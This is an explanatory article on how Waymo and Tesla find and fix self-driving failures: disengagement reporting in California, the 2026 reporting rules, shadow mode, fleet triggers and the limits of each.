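# How Self-Driving Developers Learn from Disengagements and Edge Cases

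## What a self-driving system is and how its developers learn from failures

A self-driving car has hardware and software that can do all of the driving under some set of conditions, including steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens on it. Engineers call that hardware and software an automated driving system, or ADS. Much of the software consists of neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following instructions a programmer wrote. Because developers usually cannot fix a neural network by finding a faulty line of code, they collect cases that the system handled badly, add corrected versions to the training data, retrain the network, test it, release it and look for the next failures.

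Two companies have run this loop for years in very different ways. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). It carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Tesla sells cars with software that drives while the owner supervises.

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI models pursue the aims their developers intend, cite self-driving as a large, long-running example of people improving a learned system by fixing the failures they observe. The comparison is weakest when a model's failures go unnoticed, since developers can't fix them.

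### The parts of the system

Driving software starts with sensor data, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each sensor does in the company's cars. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supplies the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings. Cameras read street signs and the colour of traffic lights. Radar tracks how fast things are moving and still works in heavy rain, fog or dust. Waymo adds a detailed map, which the software treats as one more input, so that the onboard computer can devote its processing to whatever has changed since the mapping, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The company also claims that its mileage settles an old dispute by showing that cameras alone are not enough. Its post contains no comparison with a camera-only car, so the mileage shows that Waymo's combination works but is little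 evidence about whether cameras alone would be enough.

The software then has three jobs. Perception turns the sensor readings into a description of the scene, which might include a cyclist, a parked van and a red light. Prediction estimates what the other road users will do over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and a control stage turns these into steering and braking.

For a long time developers built these stages as separate modules, each with its own models and hand-written rules. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that this modular design is easy to interpret and engineer, but that errors accumulate as each module passes its output to the next. If the perception module labels a cyclist as a signpost, the prediction module will treat it as stationary, and even a flawless planner will steer too close. An end-to-end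 design replaces the modules with one network that maps sensor readings directly to driving actions. The earliest such systems, ALVINN and later NVIDIA's DAVE-2, showed that this approach could work, but they handled rare situations poorly.

Most serious work now combines modular and end-to-end design. In a modular end-to-end system, engineers can still inspect what passes between the stages, but developers train the stages together, so training on a mistake in the final plan also corrects the perception that led to it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a version of this in which the components exchange both learned numerical representations and an explicit list of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. A separate layer then checks every path the learned driver proposes. According to the company's 2026 post, it checks them against physical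 limits and traffic law.

Written rules survive most clearly in that layer, though even there the distinction between rules and learned models is unclear, because Waymo describes the checker as AI-based. The learned parts do nearly all the seeing, predicting and proposing. Waymo once used separate models to detect pedestrians and to recognize that a light had turned green, but it has since merged such models into a few large ones.

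The choice of design affects what engineers can learn from a failure. When a car brakes for no good reason, an explicit list of objects shows whether the software detected something that was not there or detected everything correctly but planned badly. With a pure end-to-end network, the engineer may have only the sensor recording and a record of the braking.

### Level 2, level 4 and the operational design domain

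The industry sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, which SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines. SAE International is an association of engineers, and its levels turn on who does what. At level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while the human driver watches the road, catches whatever the system misses and supervises throughout. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA boils this down to "You drive, you monitor" in its *Levels of Automation*. At level 4 the system does all of the driving and also handles its own emergencies. If a part fails or the weather turns, the car has to bring itself to a safe stop without expecting help from anyone inside. (Level 3 lies between the two: the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request.)

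According to SAE International, the manufacturer assigns a feature's level based on what it intends the feature to do. No test measures the level, so it does not indicate quality. A prototype level 4 car with a safety driver in the front seat, ready to take over, can look identical to a level 2 car from the pavement, but it is still level 4. A level 2 product that goes a month without a mistake remains level 2, because its owner still has to supervise it.

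A level 4 car can still get help from a human. SAE allows for remote assistance, in which a person at a distance advises the car without driving it. In SAE's example, a car stops for an object in its lane, and the assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to carry on.

A system's level means little without its operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the developer built it for, such as road types, places, speeds, weather and hours of the day. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have met the definition of level 4 for decades, because almost nothing unexpected can reach them. A level 3 system on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder problem. Developers of level 4 systems can deal with some failures by shrinking the domain, for instance by not driving in snow, and they can expect new kinds of failure each time they enlarge it.

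According to SAE, level 3 and level 4 features monitor their own limits and do not operate outside them, but level 2 features don't have to. Customers can therefore use a supervised system in places its developer did not plan for, which affects the data.

### One failure, taken round the loop

In 2021, Tesla owner Andy Weedman found that his Model 3 kept braking hard on the same stretch of road while he was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* recounted how he eventually traced the cause to a billboard that reminded drivers to stop for school buses and showed a police officer beside a stop sign. The software had recognised the sign but not that it was a picture. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* credited the software with spotting the sign even on an unlit billboard,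 but pointed out that almost no human would make the mistake.

Jalopnik's article covers the failure and not any repair, so the steps below are the general procedure, with the billboard as the example.

First, someone or something has to notice the failure. In this case, it was an irritated owner with a camera. A developer cannot count on that, so it would search the fleet's records for a pattern, such as a car braking where the map shows no stop sign while the driver presses the accelerator to override the braking.

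One recording is not enough to train on, because a network that sees only Weedman's billboard may learn to ignore only that billboard. The developer therefore searches for similar moments, such as stop signs on other advertisements, on the backs of lorries and on T-shirts. Some of these will look quite different. The year before, Burger King had run a campaign around a Tesla on Autopilot that apparently mistook one of its restaurant signs for a stop sign and began to slow down, though The Next Web's *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (2020) treated the story with some caution. The search must also find real stop signs in front of billboards, which are needed for retraining. Since nobody can label everything, Xu and colleagues suggest ranking situations by a score that adds up how dangerous each one is, how unsure the current model is about it and how far it lies from the existing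 training data. The score has to be recomputed as the model improves, because the model learns little from cases it already handles well.

Next, people or labelling software mark each example as either a sign that applies to the car or a picture of one. Xu and colleagues recommend human labels for rare and dangerous scenes and automatic labels for common scenes, where a few labelling errors do less harm. If the old labels did not make this distinction, the developer has to relabel those examples. Real stop signs also take work. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, gave a video presentation on what it took to train the company's cars to recognise them.

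The developer then retrains the network on the enlarged data, which can introduce a new fault. Jalopnik pointed out that a car that has learned to disregard stop signs on billboards might also disregard a real one that, from the camera's angle, appears to be part of the billboard behind it. The car would then drive through the junction without stopping, whereas the original fault causes needless braking, which can get a car hit from behind.

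The developer therefore has to test the new version on both the billboard scene and a large stock of ordinary stop signs, mostly in simulation. The simplest method, open-loop simulation, replays a recording in which the other cars do exactly what they did originally. If the new version no longer brakes, the traffic behind it still slows down as though it had. Closed-loop simulation lets the surrounding traffic respond to the new behaviour.

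A version that passes goes out to the fleet. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) states that before any software update that affects safety, the company repeats the analysis it first used to decide that its cars were ready, against twelve acceptance criteria. This is Waymo's account of its own practice, and Waymo itself decides whether to release the update.

After the release, the developer watches for both kinds of error. Fewer complaints about phantom braking would look like success even if the cars had started to miss a few real signs.

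Engineers call the whole cycle a data engine or data flywheel. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) summarise it as flagging errors in live use, sending them back for relabelling, retraining the model and redeploying it. They expect each cycle to improve both the model and its dataset.

### Why a list of situations would not do

Developers have to learn from failures because nobody knows how to list every situation a car might meet and the right response to each. Even "ignore stop signs on billboards" needs a definition of a billboard that excludes a trailer on which a road crew has mounted a real sign. An edge case is a rare situation that the system handles badly or never met in training. Waymo, which has driven more driverless miles than almost any other company, concedes that finding every edge case on the road is impossible. Each one is rare,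 but there are so many kinds, known collectively as the long tail, that together they account for a large share of the failures that remain.

People in the industry have underestimated how hard the remaining problems are. In the summer of 2020 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company was very close to level 5, driving anywhere without limits, with only "many small problems" left to solve. Jalopnik's writer replied that the small problems were the hard part. Events so far support the writer. MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) noted that in October 2026 the software Tesla sells to customers still required active supervision.

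The other reason developers need a loop instead of a single round of fixes is that an update can break what worked, which engineers call a regression. A network stores what it has learned across many shared numerical weights, so training on billboards also changes weights it uses for school buses and temporary signs. In the extreme case, called catastrophic forgetting, a network loses an old skill while it learns a new one. Hand-written rules also interfere with one another, but a programmer can read them. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers record the exact data used to train each version of the model, so that they can trace a regression to the examples that caused it.

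### Two kinds of fleet

What developers can learn from failures depends on which cars supply the data. Tesla's main source is its customers' cars. It has delivered more than 10 million vehicles, according to The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* (2026), but far fewer run Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a level 2 system. Tesla's third-quarter report, as relayed by Tesla Mag's *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct* (2026), lists 1.74 million active subscriptions. The system had driven over 9 billion supervised miles by early 2026, according to Abbaspour and colleagues.

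Waymo owns its cars and runs them as taxis. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), citing Semafor, reports that the company has roughly 4,000 cars. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel and were adding about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

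Tesla's supervised total is therefore about thirty times larger, which is a big advantage for finding rare situations. If a situation comes up once in 100 million miles, Waymo's cars would have met it two or three times in their whole driverless history, and Tesla's about ninety times, on more varied roads.

When the driver of a supervised car takes over, the developer learns that something may have gone wrong, but not how the software would have handled the next two seconds. A driverless car records the whole event, including any crash, because no one is there to take over, but that also means no driver can flag the problem. Waymo instead has to find failures through software that reviews the driving, feedback from riders and residents, and the cars' requests for remote assistance.

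Waymo argues that only driverless miles bring a system to maturity, because people and simulations smooth over situations unnoticed. It calls trying to reach maturity by improving driver assistance "a false summit". The argument is plausible, but it also favours Waymo, which has the most driverless miles. Tesla is taking the approach Waymo rejects, and Abbaspour and colleagues describe 10 billion supervised miles as Tesla's target for safe unsupervised driving.

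Waymo and Tesla have each run cars both with and without human drivers. Waymo relied heavily on data from human drivers in its earlier years, and it still has people drive and map a new city first. Tesla has run a small driverless taxi service alongside its customer cars, mainly in Texas and Florida. Tesla Mag reports that Tesla had reached nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by the end of September 2026, less than one per cent of Waymo's total.

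## Disengagements by safety drivers

Developers test new driving software on public roads with a safety driver at the wheel. Engineers call the switch from automated to human control a disengagement. Within a company, each one is a sign of a possible failure. From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the testing permits, required companies to report their test fleets' disengagements every year and published the results, until it replaced the system in 2026. By 2020 the companies were questioning the value of the data, according to Claims Journal (2020), but the US public had no other standardised measure of the technology. The companies' criticism had some merit, though they also had an interest in avoiding comparison.

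### What California counted

Under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, a disengagement occurs in a car with a test driver when the technology detects a failure or when safe driving requires the driver to take manual control immediately. In a car with nobody at the wheel, it occurs when safety requires someone to switch the technology off. Taking the wheel at the end of a shift does not meet this definition, and arguably neither does taking over out of caution when the car would have coped.

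Each company filed a report once a year, covering the twelve months to the end of November. For every disengagement, it gave the type of road, whether a driver was in the car, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated the disengagement. It also had to describe the facts, such as weather, road works or a collision, in language that a non-technical person could follow. The report listed the miles each car had driven in autonomous mode every month. Companies did not have to hand over recordings or explain how they had fixed the fault.

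The reports left out a great deal of driving. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), they excluded driving on private roads, in other states and in simulation, as well as any system below level 3, such as the supervised software in Tesla's customer cars. Companies also did not report disengagements for cars running under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers.

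### One takeover, from the road to the report

Suppose a test car is passing a double-parked van when a cyclist comes around the front of it. The safety driver brakes before the software begins to slow the car, and the cyclist passes safely. The car's log holds the sensor data, the objects the software was tracking, the commands it was issuing and when the driver pressed the brake. California's 2026 rules give an idea of what such a log contains. Under the text of those rules, the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the department can request up to 30 seconds of data from before a reported system failure. The data can include the distance and closing speed to nearby objects, the system's own braking and steering commands, and camera footage that shows what it was tracking.

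After a safety driver takes over, someone at the company decides why it happened. The software may have missed a cyclist behind a van, or it may have tracked the cyclist and wrongly predicted that the cyclist would stop. Its plan may also have been sound, with braking due to start half a second after the driver braked.

Public labels are much coarser. Waymo attributed most of its 2016 disengagements to "software glitches" and dozens of others to unwanted manoeuvres, perception discrepancies or reckless road users, according to a Verge report reposted on techyes.pages.dev. A disengagement involving the cyclist and the van could fit any of these four categories.

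Anyone who studies causes from the filings has to rely on these labels, and on data spread unevenly across companies. The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) counted 6,570 disengagements by all companies in the 2023 reporting year. Apple, which was then testing 67 cars, accounted for 3,194 of them, so nearly half of the causes recorded that year depend on how Apple's staff filled in the form.

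The 2023 filings were the first to separate disengagements started by the driver from those started by the system. Drivers started most of them, including 191 of Waymo's 212, 2,391 of Apple's 3,194 and all four of Zoox's. Most of what developers learn from disengagements therefore begins with a person's judgement that something looked wrong.

When the driving system shuts itself down, the cause can be an ordinary coding error, which may not be true of the cyclist case. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a centre divider and a traffic sign. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, describes NHTSA's findings. The driving system had shut itself down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The fault was in a diagnostic check that could mistake a harmless rounding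 difference for an error in the car's location. Pony.ai corrected the code, and NHTSA accepted the remedy.

To find out whether a safety driver's takeover was necessary, engineers rebuild the scene in simulation from the recording, leave out the driver's braking and let the software continue. If the simulated car hits a cyclist, for example, engineers give the case top priority. If it stops comfortably, the takeover was unnecessary, and they may file the case as harmless. The result depends on how realistically the simulated cyclist reacts. The company that builds the simulation also looks better when it shows no crash.

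The simulation result can determine whether the public hears of the takeover. The Robot Report notes that when simulation shows the car would have responded properly, some companies might report the disengagement and others might not. The legal definition allows both, because it covers only takeovers that safety "requires". The DMV later described the old rule more broadly than its text, as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

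Leaving out disengagements that simulation shows to be unnecessary can greatly lower a company's reported total. Waymo reported 174 disengagements in the year to November 2025. If simulation had shown nine in ten of them to be unnecessary and Waymo had left those out, it would have reported about 17 for the same driving.

### Miles per disengagement

Journalists and campaigners usually divide a company's test miles by its disengagements. California's DMV reported more than 9 million test miles for the latest reporting year, December 2024 to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* tallied the filings of the largest testers. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, was arguing against a ballot measure that Uber supported, but its arithmetic is correct. Nuro, whose software Uber plans to use in robotaxis, went from one disengagement every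 2,044 miles to one every 646.

Figures for the earlier years come from press tallies of the same state filings. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) covers 2020, and The Robot Report covers 2023. Two more Verge reports, reposted on techyes.pages.dev and thevergetoday.pages.dev, cover Waymo in 2021 and Nuro in 2019. Waymo's 2021 mileage figures are based on its reported rate of 0.126 disengagements per 1,000 miles, which does not match the article's figure of one per 7,200 miles.

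| Company | Year to November | Test miles counted | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2020 | about 629,000 | 21 | 29,945 |
| Waymo | 2021 | about 2.3 million | 292 | about 7,900 |
| Waymo | 2023 | 3,669,962 | 212 | 17,311 |
| Waymo | 2025 | 3,346,708 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 2023 | 710,409 | 4 | 177,602 |
| Zoox | 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 2019 | 68,762 | 34 | 2,022 |
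| Nuro | 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| Nuro | 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Waymo's miles per disengagement rose quickly before 2020. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) reported the company's claim that it had improved from 5,600 miles to 11,000, but called disengagements "a messy statistic."

The DMV warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies, and even one company's figures are hard to compare from year to year. The table is therefore not reliable evidence that Waymo's software was worse in 2025 than in 2020, that Zoox's was three times as good as Waymo's, or that Nuro's failed to improve for five years and then got worse.

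### Why the number misleads

A company can report no disengagements and still have a serious crash. The companies that reported none in 2023 were AutoX, Mercedes-Benz and Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors funded. Cruise's cars had covered about 2.6 million test miles, most of them with no driver. In October 2023, a human driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash.

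Apple, at the other extreme, averaged one disengagement every 142 miles, while Zoox drove about 1,250 times as far between disengagements that year. Software quality probably explains some of that gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

Disengagement counts also depend on where and what a company tests. The Robot Report points out that cars run into fewer problems on quiet roads than in a busy city centre, and that Waymo's service area was the largest and most varied of the leading testers. Waymo attributed its jump from 21 disengagements to 292 to the introduction of a new vehicle. A new city should have a similar effect. Nuro's decline in 2025 may have a similar cause, since it was preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, but the totals cannot show whether it does. A company that tested only on streets its cars already handled well would report an improving trend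 but learn very little.

A developer that tells its safety drivers to take over at the first doubt runs safer tests but has a worse disengagement rate. Publishing these rates gives companies a reason to want drivers who wait longer before taking over. This is the wrong incentive, because the safety driver is the last protection for other people on the road.

Small counts add noise. Zoox's 177,602 miles in 2023 rests on four takeovers. Four more, perhaps from one nervous driver, would have halved it.

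Driverless miles are the biggest problem for disengagement data, because nobody is at the wheel to take over. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives 552,895 driverless test miles for the year to November 2024, about 12 per cent of the total. The following year, according to the California State Assembly, driverless cars drove 4.192 million test miles, nearly half of the total. Waymo's passenger service, which runs under a deployment permit, has driven far more miles that the disengagement reports don't include.

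These driverless miles also affect calculations of miles per disengagement. The Robot Report's 2023 figure of 17,311 for Waymo counts only miles with a safety driver. Including Waymo's 1.19 million driverless test miles would raise it to about 22,900. The 2025 tallies also appear to exclude driverless miles, since those for Waymo, Zoox and Nuro add up to 4.7 million miles, close to the roughly 4.8 million left after subtracting driverless miles from the state's total.

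Removing safety drivers also changes which miles count toward the disengagement rate. A developer removes the driver where the software already performs well and keeps one where it doesn't, such as in a new city. The remaining safety-driver miles are harder, so miles per disengagement can fall even as the software improves.

### What replaced the reports in 2026

California's DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that dropped disengagement reporting. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and stakeholders had pressed for a narrower measure that excluded routine takeovers. Companies now file monthly reports on several kinds of events instead. This requirement began 120 days after the rules took effect, which means late August 2026 if the count starts at adoption.

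The closest successor to the disengagement is what the rules call a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", a malfunction that stops the system from reliably doing its share of the driving, including by degrading its performance. Companies must report every time a test driver takes over in response to one, with the time, the coordinates and a cause from categories that include software, hardware, weather and other road users. This applies regardless of what their simulations predict would have happened, so companies can no longer leave out takeovers they judge harmless.

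The word "malfunction" may leave another gap in the public record. In the cyclist case, nothing broke, and the software ran as built but braked too late, or would have. A company could reasonably call this a poor decision rather than a malfunction and leave it out of its report, while another might report it as degraded performance. If the first interpretation prevails, the record will include sensor faults and crashed computers but omit many edge cases.

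Companies must also report hard braking by their test cars. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared, roughly half the acceleration due to gravity, for at least half a second. The company must say what kind of object triggered the braking, and can answer "no recognized object". If a test car braked for nothing, there would therefore be a public record of it, unlike when the Tesla kept stopping for a billboard.

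The rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Before the rules were final, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA, 2025) objected in a letter that this would leave out nearly every street in San Francisco, where most of California's automated driving had taken place, but the DMV kept the threshold. The agency also observed that hard braking can reflect either excellent driving or unduly risky driving, so counts of it need details about the events.

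Companies must report immobilisations of driverless cars, in which a car stops in an active travel lane and cannot continue until a person drives or retrieves it. According to the California State Assembly's paper, the DMV had previously learned of these only from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. SFMTA worried that a car waiting 20 minutes for a remote assistant might not count as immobilised, and that companies would decide for themselves which lanes were "active".

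Except for the braking reports, these duties also apply to deployed cars, which the old system did not cover. Companies must also submit any notice police issue for a traffic violation. The department can restrict where or when a company drives without suspending its permit. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reported that in November 2026, after several incidents, the department barred Waymo from state freeways as an "imminent hazard".

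### What a takeover teaches a model

When a safety driver takes over, the developer gets a record of a moment when the car was probably going wrong and an example of what a person did about it. Both need work before they are useful for training.

Safety drivers usually disengage the system late, because people react after a problem becomes visible. The software may have made its mistake several seconds earlier, for instance by choosing the lane that put the car next to a van. If an engineer starts the clip when the driver first touches the brake, it will mostly show the consequences of the error.

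The safety driver's correction also comes late, because it starts from a position that a good driver would have avoided. A network that copies it may learn to brake hard beside vans instead of slowing down before reaching them. Developers therefore often want an example of the whole approach done well, which a takeover doesn't supply.

Safety drivers' habits add a bias that is harder to see. Suppose a team of drivers distrusts the software around cyclists and always takes over early, but trusts it at junctions. The developer will collect hundreds of clips with cyclists, most of them harmless, and almost none from junctions, even if the car regularly turns a little too close to pedestrians. Retraining on these clips would make the car more timid around cyclists and leave its turns unchanged. The drivers would then take over less often, and miles per disengagement would rise, although the car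 might be no safer.

Simulation can fix part of this problem, since engineers can replay the cyclist clips without the driver's intervention and discard those in which the car would have coped. Before simulation can help with the junctions, a developer has to find those turns by searching driving in which nobody intervened, because no driver marked them as failures.

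## Shadow mode and triggered collection in customers' cars

Tesla finds failures even when nobody intervenes by running unfinished software in customers' cars while the customers drive, which engineers call shadow mode. The new network uses the live camera images to work out what it sees or what it would do, but its output never reaches the steering or the brakes. A program in the car compares that output with something else, such as what the driver did, and saves the moments where the two differ, so it can record a failure the driver never noticed. Because the customer was driving from the start, the recording also shows how a person handled the whole approach, which a recording of a safety driver's late takeover does not.

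For years outsiders did not know how much Tesla used the technique. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) reports that its writer had asked experts and found none who could say. Elon Musk answered the question at Autonomy Day, a Tesla presentation in April 2019, when he said that the network watches and learns whether Autopilot is on or off. However, the network in the car does not change as it drives. The car sends recordings to Tesla, which retrains the network on its own computers and later sends the new version to every car. Musk told reporters in 2015 that "when one car learns something, they all learn it" (Fortune, 2015), but this is true only after Tesla has retrained the network and updated the cars.

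### Cut-ins, where the next few seconds supply the label

Karpathy's example at Autonomy Day was the cut-in, when a car in the next lane moves into yours. *Sure about that?*, a post on a Tesla owners' forum, describes the steps, based on the video of his talk. A network in shadow mode constantly predicts whether a neighbouring car is about to move over. When it predicts a cut-in, a program waits, say, three seconds and counts a failure if that car is not in front. The program can also look for cars that moved in when the network had not predicted it.

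Either way, the clip already includes the correct answer, so no one has to watch it. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019) reported that Tesla kept the predictor in shadow mode until its engineers were confident in it, then switched it on in customers' cars about three months before the event.

These labels take little effort to produce, but some are wrong. If a car moves over after four seconds and the program checks at three, the prediction counts as a false alarm. The same happens when a driver wanted to move over but gave up because the Tesla's driver closed the gap. Once the car acts on the predictions, they also affect the labels, because a Tesla that slows for an expected cut-in opens a gap and makes the cut-in more likely.

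### Stop signs, where people must label

Tesla's Autopilot also struggled with stop signs half hidden by leaves. Engineers knew this partly because the boxes the software drew around the signs flickered on and off, which real signs don't do. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, the team used images it already had to train a small detector for obscured signs, then sent it to the fleet to collect similar images. The cars returned tens of thousands of them.

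A detector used in this way is a trigger, a rule or small model that selects the moments the car saves and uploads. It doesn't have to be very accurate. A false alarm takes one upload and a few seconds of somebody's time, whereas Tesla never learns of a sign that the detector misses, so it makes sense to set a trigger to fire too often.

People have to label these images because the next few seconds of driving do not show the correct label. A driver who stops may be stopping for the sign, a pedestrian or a queue, and a driver who carries on may have ignored the sign. Later frames often show the sign more clearly, but they do not show whether it applies to the car's lane or is only a picture, like the one on Andy Weedman's billboard.

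### The seven rounds of 2021

By June 2021 Tesla had combined these pieces into a routine, which Karpathy described at a workshop at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. Tesla had begun shipping cars without radar, so it needed a network that could estimate the distance, speed and acceleration of other vehicles from cameras alone. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) gives the fullest account of the talk, and Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR ‘21* lists the steps of the routine.

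Tesla first trained a network on a starting dataset and put it into customers' cars in shadow mode. Software in the cars compared the new network's output with that of the older network in use, with the radar and with the driver's behaviour. Engineers had written 221 triggers by hand. Some looked for contradictions, such as two cameras disagreeing about an object or the cameras disagreeing with the radar. Others looked for situations the engineers expected to be hard, such as a tunnel entrance or a car with something strapped to its roof.

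A much larger network at Tesla then labelled the clips. It was too slow to run in a car, but it did not have to work in real time, and it could process each clip forwards and backwards. If a lorry disappears into a cloud of snow and comes out two seconds later, the network in the car has to estimate where it went, while the labelling network can use later frames to fill in the missing positions. Radar readings served as a further check, and people corrected the remaining errors. Karpathy did not say how much correction was needed.

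Engineers also turned the wrong predictions into tests that later versions have to pass, and added similar examples to the training data. The test clips should stay out of the training data, because a network trained on them may pass by memorising them. Tesla then retrained the network and sent it out in shadow mode again.

Tesla completed this loop seven times in about four months. The final dataset held one million ten-second clips with six billion labelled objects, and took up 1.5 petabytes. Each clip had about 6,000 labels on average, presumably because the same car was counted again in every frame. The clips added up to only about 2,800 hours of driving, and the dataset's value lay in how Tesla had chosen them.

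Radar helped find the errors and label the clips, a bigger role than Tesla's argument against it suggests. Karpathy said the cameras had become so much better that the radar was starting to "contribute noise", but cars built without radar cannot provide this check on the cameras.

### What changed by 2025 and 2026

The network Karpathy described produced a list of objects with their distances and speeds. Tesla has since replaced it with a single end-to-end network. Ashok Elluswamy, who now leads Tesla's AI team, described the new network at another computer-vision workshop in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025).

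The collection methods have changed less. Elluswamy said that Tesla filters 500 years of driving data, more than it could ever store, using explicit triggers, small networks aimed at particular scenarios, and comparisons between what the model predicted and what happened. The Tesla news site Teslarati reports that the fleet produces those 500 years of data every day. At that rate, the fleet needs less than a minute to drive as much as the whole 2021 dataset contains.

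End-to-end driving makes the comparison with the driver harder to interpret. If two estimates of the distance to the car ahead disagree, at least one is wrong, but there is often more than one right way to brake. Elluswamy pointed out that a driver can brake early and gently or late and hard, and that what people want varies with the situation. A difference between the network and the driver may therefore be a failure or only a matter of preference. Tesla can still prompt the network to report objects, traffic lights and road edges, and engineers can check those reports, but only the steering and acceleration commands move the car.

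In his June 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy called evaluation the most difficult problem in self-driving. A car can drive safely for a year and then have one failure that stops the programme. He said that Tesla keeps adding to a database of rare situations and tests new software versions on it, including clips in which an owner took over. In one of these clips, the old software passed too close to a person walking a dog at night, and the newer software kept further away.

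### What a silent model cannot find out

Shadow mode works well for predicting cut-ins because the silent network's prediction doesn't affect whether the other driver moves over. It works much less well for the car's own driving.

A Tesla is travelling at 12 metres per second (27 mph), 28 metres behind a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second, so it will catch up in four seconds. After one second, the driver starts to pull out. The network running in shadow mode would have kept going straight, so its heading differs from the driver's by about three degrees.

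| Time | What the recording shows | The network's output for that image | If the network had been driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Cyclist 28 m ahead | Straight on, like the owner | Cyclist 28 m ahead |
| 1 s | Owner starts to pull out | Straight on, unlike the owner | Cyclist 21 m ahead, in its path |
| 3 s | Cyclist 7 m ahead, off to the right | Straight on, like the owner | Cyclist 7 m ahead, in its path |
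| 4 s | Car alongside the cyclist, road clear | Straight on, like the owner | Collision, unless it has slowed down |

The network's output differs briefly from the owner's driving, then matches it for the rest of the clip. The match doesn't show that the network would have handled the cyclist safely, because from the moment the owner pulled out, every image came from a place where the network's car would not have been. The network might have slowed down and followed the cyclist safely, or it might have hit him. The recording can't be used to tell which, because it has no frame in which the cyclist is a few metres ahead and directly in the car's path.

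Elluswamy acknowledged a version of this problem in 2025, when he said that a model's scores on recordings "might look amazing" without carrying over to how the car drives. As with takeovers, the remedy is simulation, which has limits too. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) acknowledges that the company's simulated collisions show what could have happened but cannot establish for certain what would have.

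A different weakness of triggers is that somebody has to think of them. An attendee at the 2021 talk asked whether Tesla could automate the writing of triggers. Karpathy replied that general triggers would not match how the network actually fails, and that a person has to intuit that, for example, tunnels are a challenge. Dynamically Typed jokingly suggested a 222nd trigger, for a moving truck with unlit traffic lights on its back. A situation usually has to cause trouble before anyone writes a trigger for it. Comparing predictions with what happened catches some failures that nobody thought of, but only those where the two differ.

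Elluswamy said that a random sample of the fleet's driving would be mostly dull motorway, so Tesla also uses its collection methods to build the test set. A situation that no trigger picks up could therefore be missing from both the training data and the tests, and the test results would not show it.

Sometimes the driver is wrong. If owners habitually roll through a stop sign, a network that stops properly will disagree with them, and a developer that treats the driver's action as correct will train the network out of stopping properly. If neither the driver nor the network notices a child between two parked cars, and the child stays put, there is no disagreement and the car saves nothing. Engineers interviewed for *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023) noted that some human mistakes in a dataset, such as a crash caused by a drunk driver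 or by someone doing 200 km/h, may be irrelevant to a system that obeys the law. They also had no sure way to tell whether they had collected all the relevant situations.

### How much outsiders have confirmed

Nearly everything above comes from Tesla's own presentations. TechTalks and Dynamically Typed give the same 2021 figures, but both were reporting Karpathy's talk, so they confirm only that he gave those figures. Elluswamy chose the clips he showed, and he ended his 2025 talk by encouraging the audience to work for Tesla.

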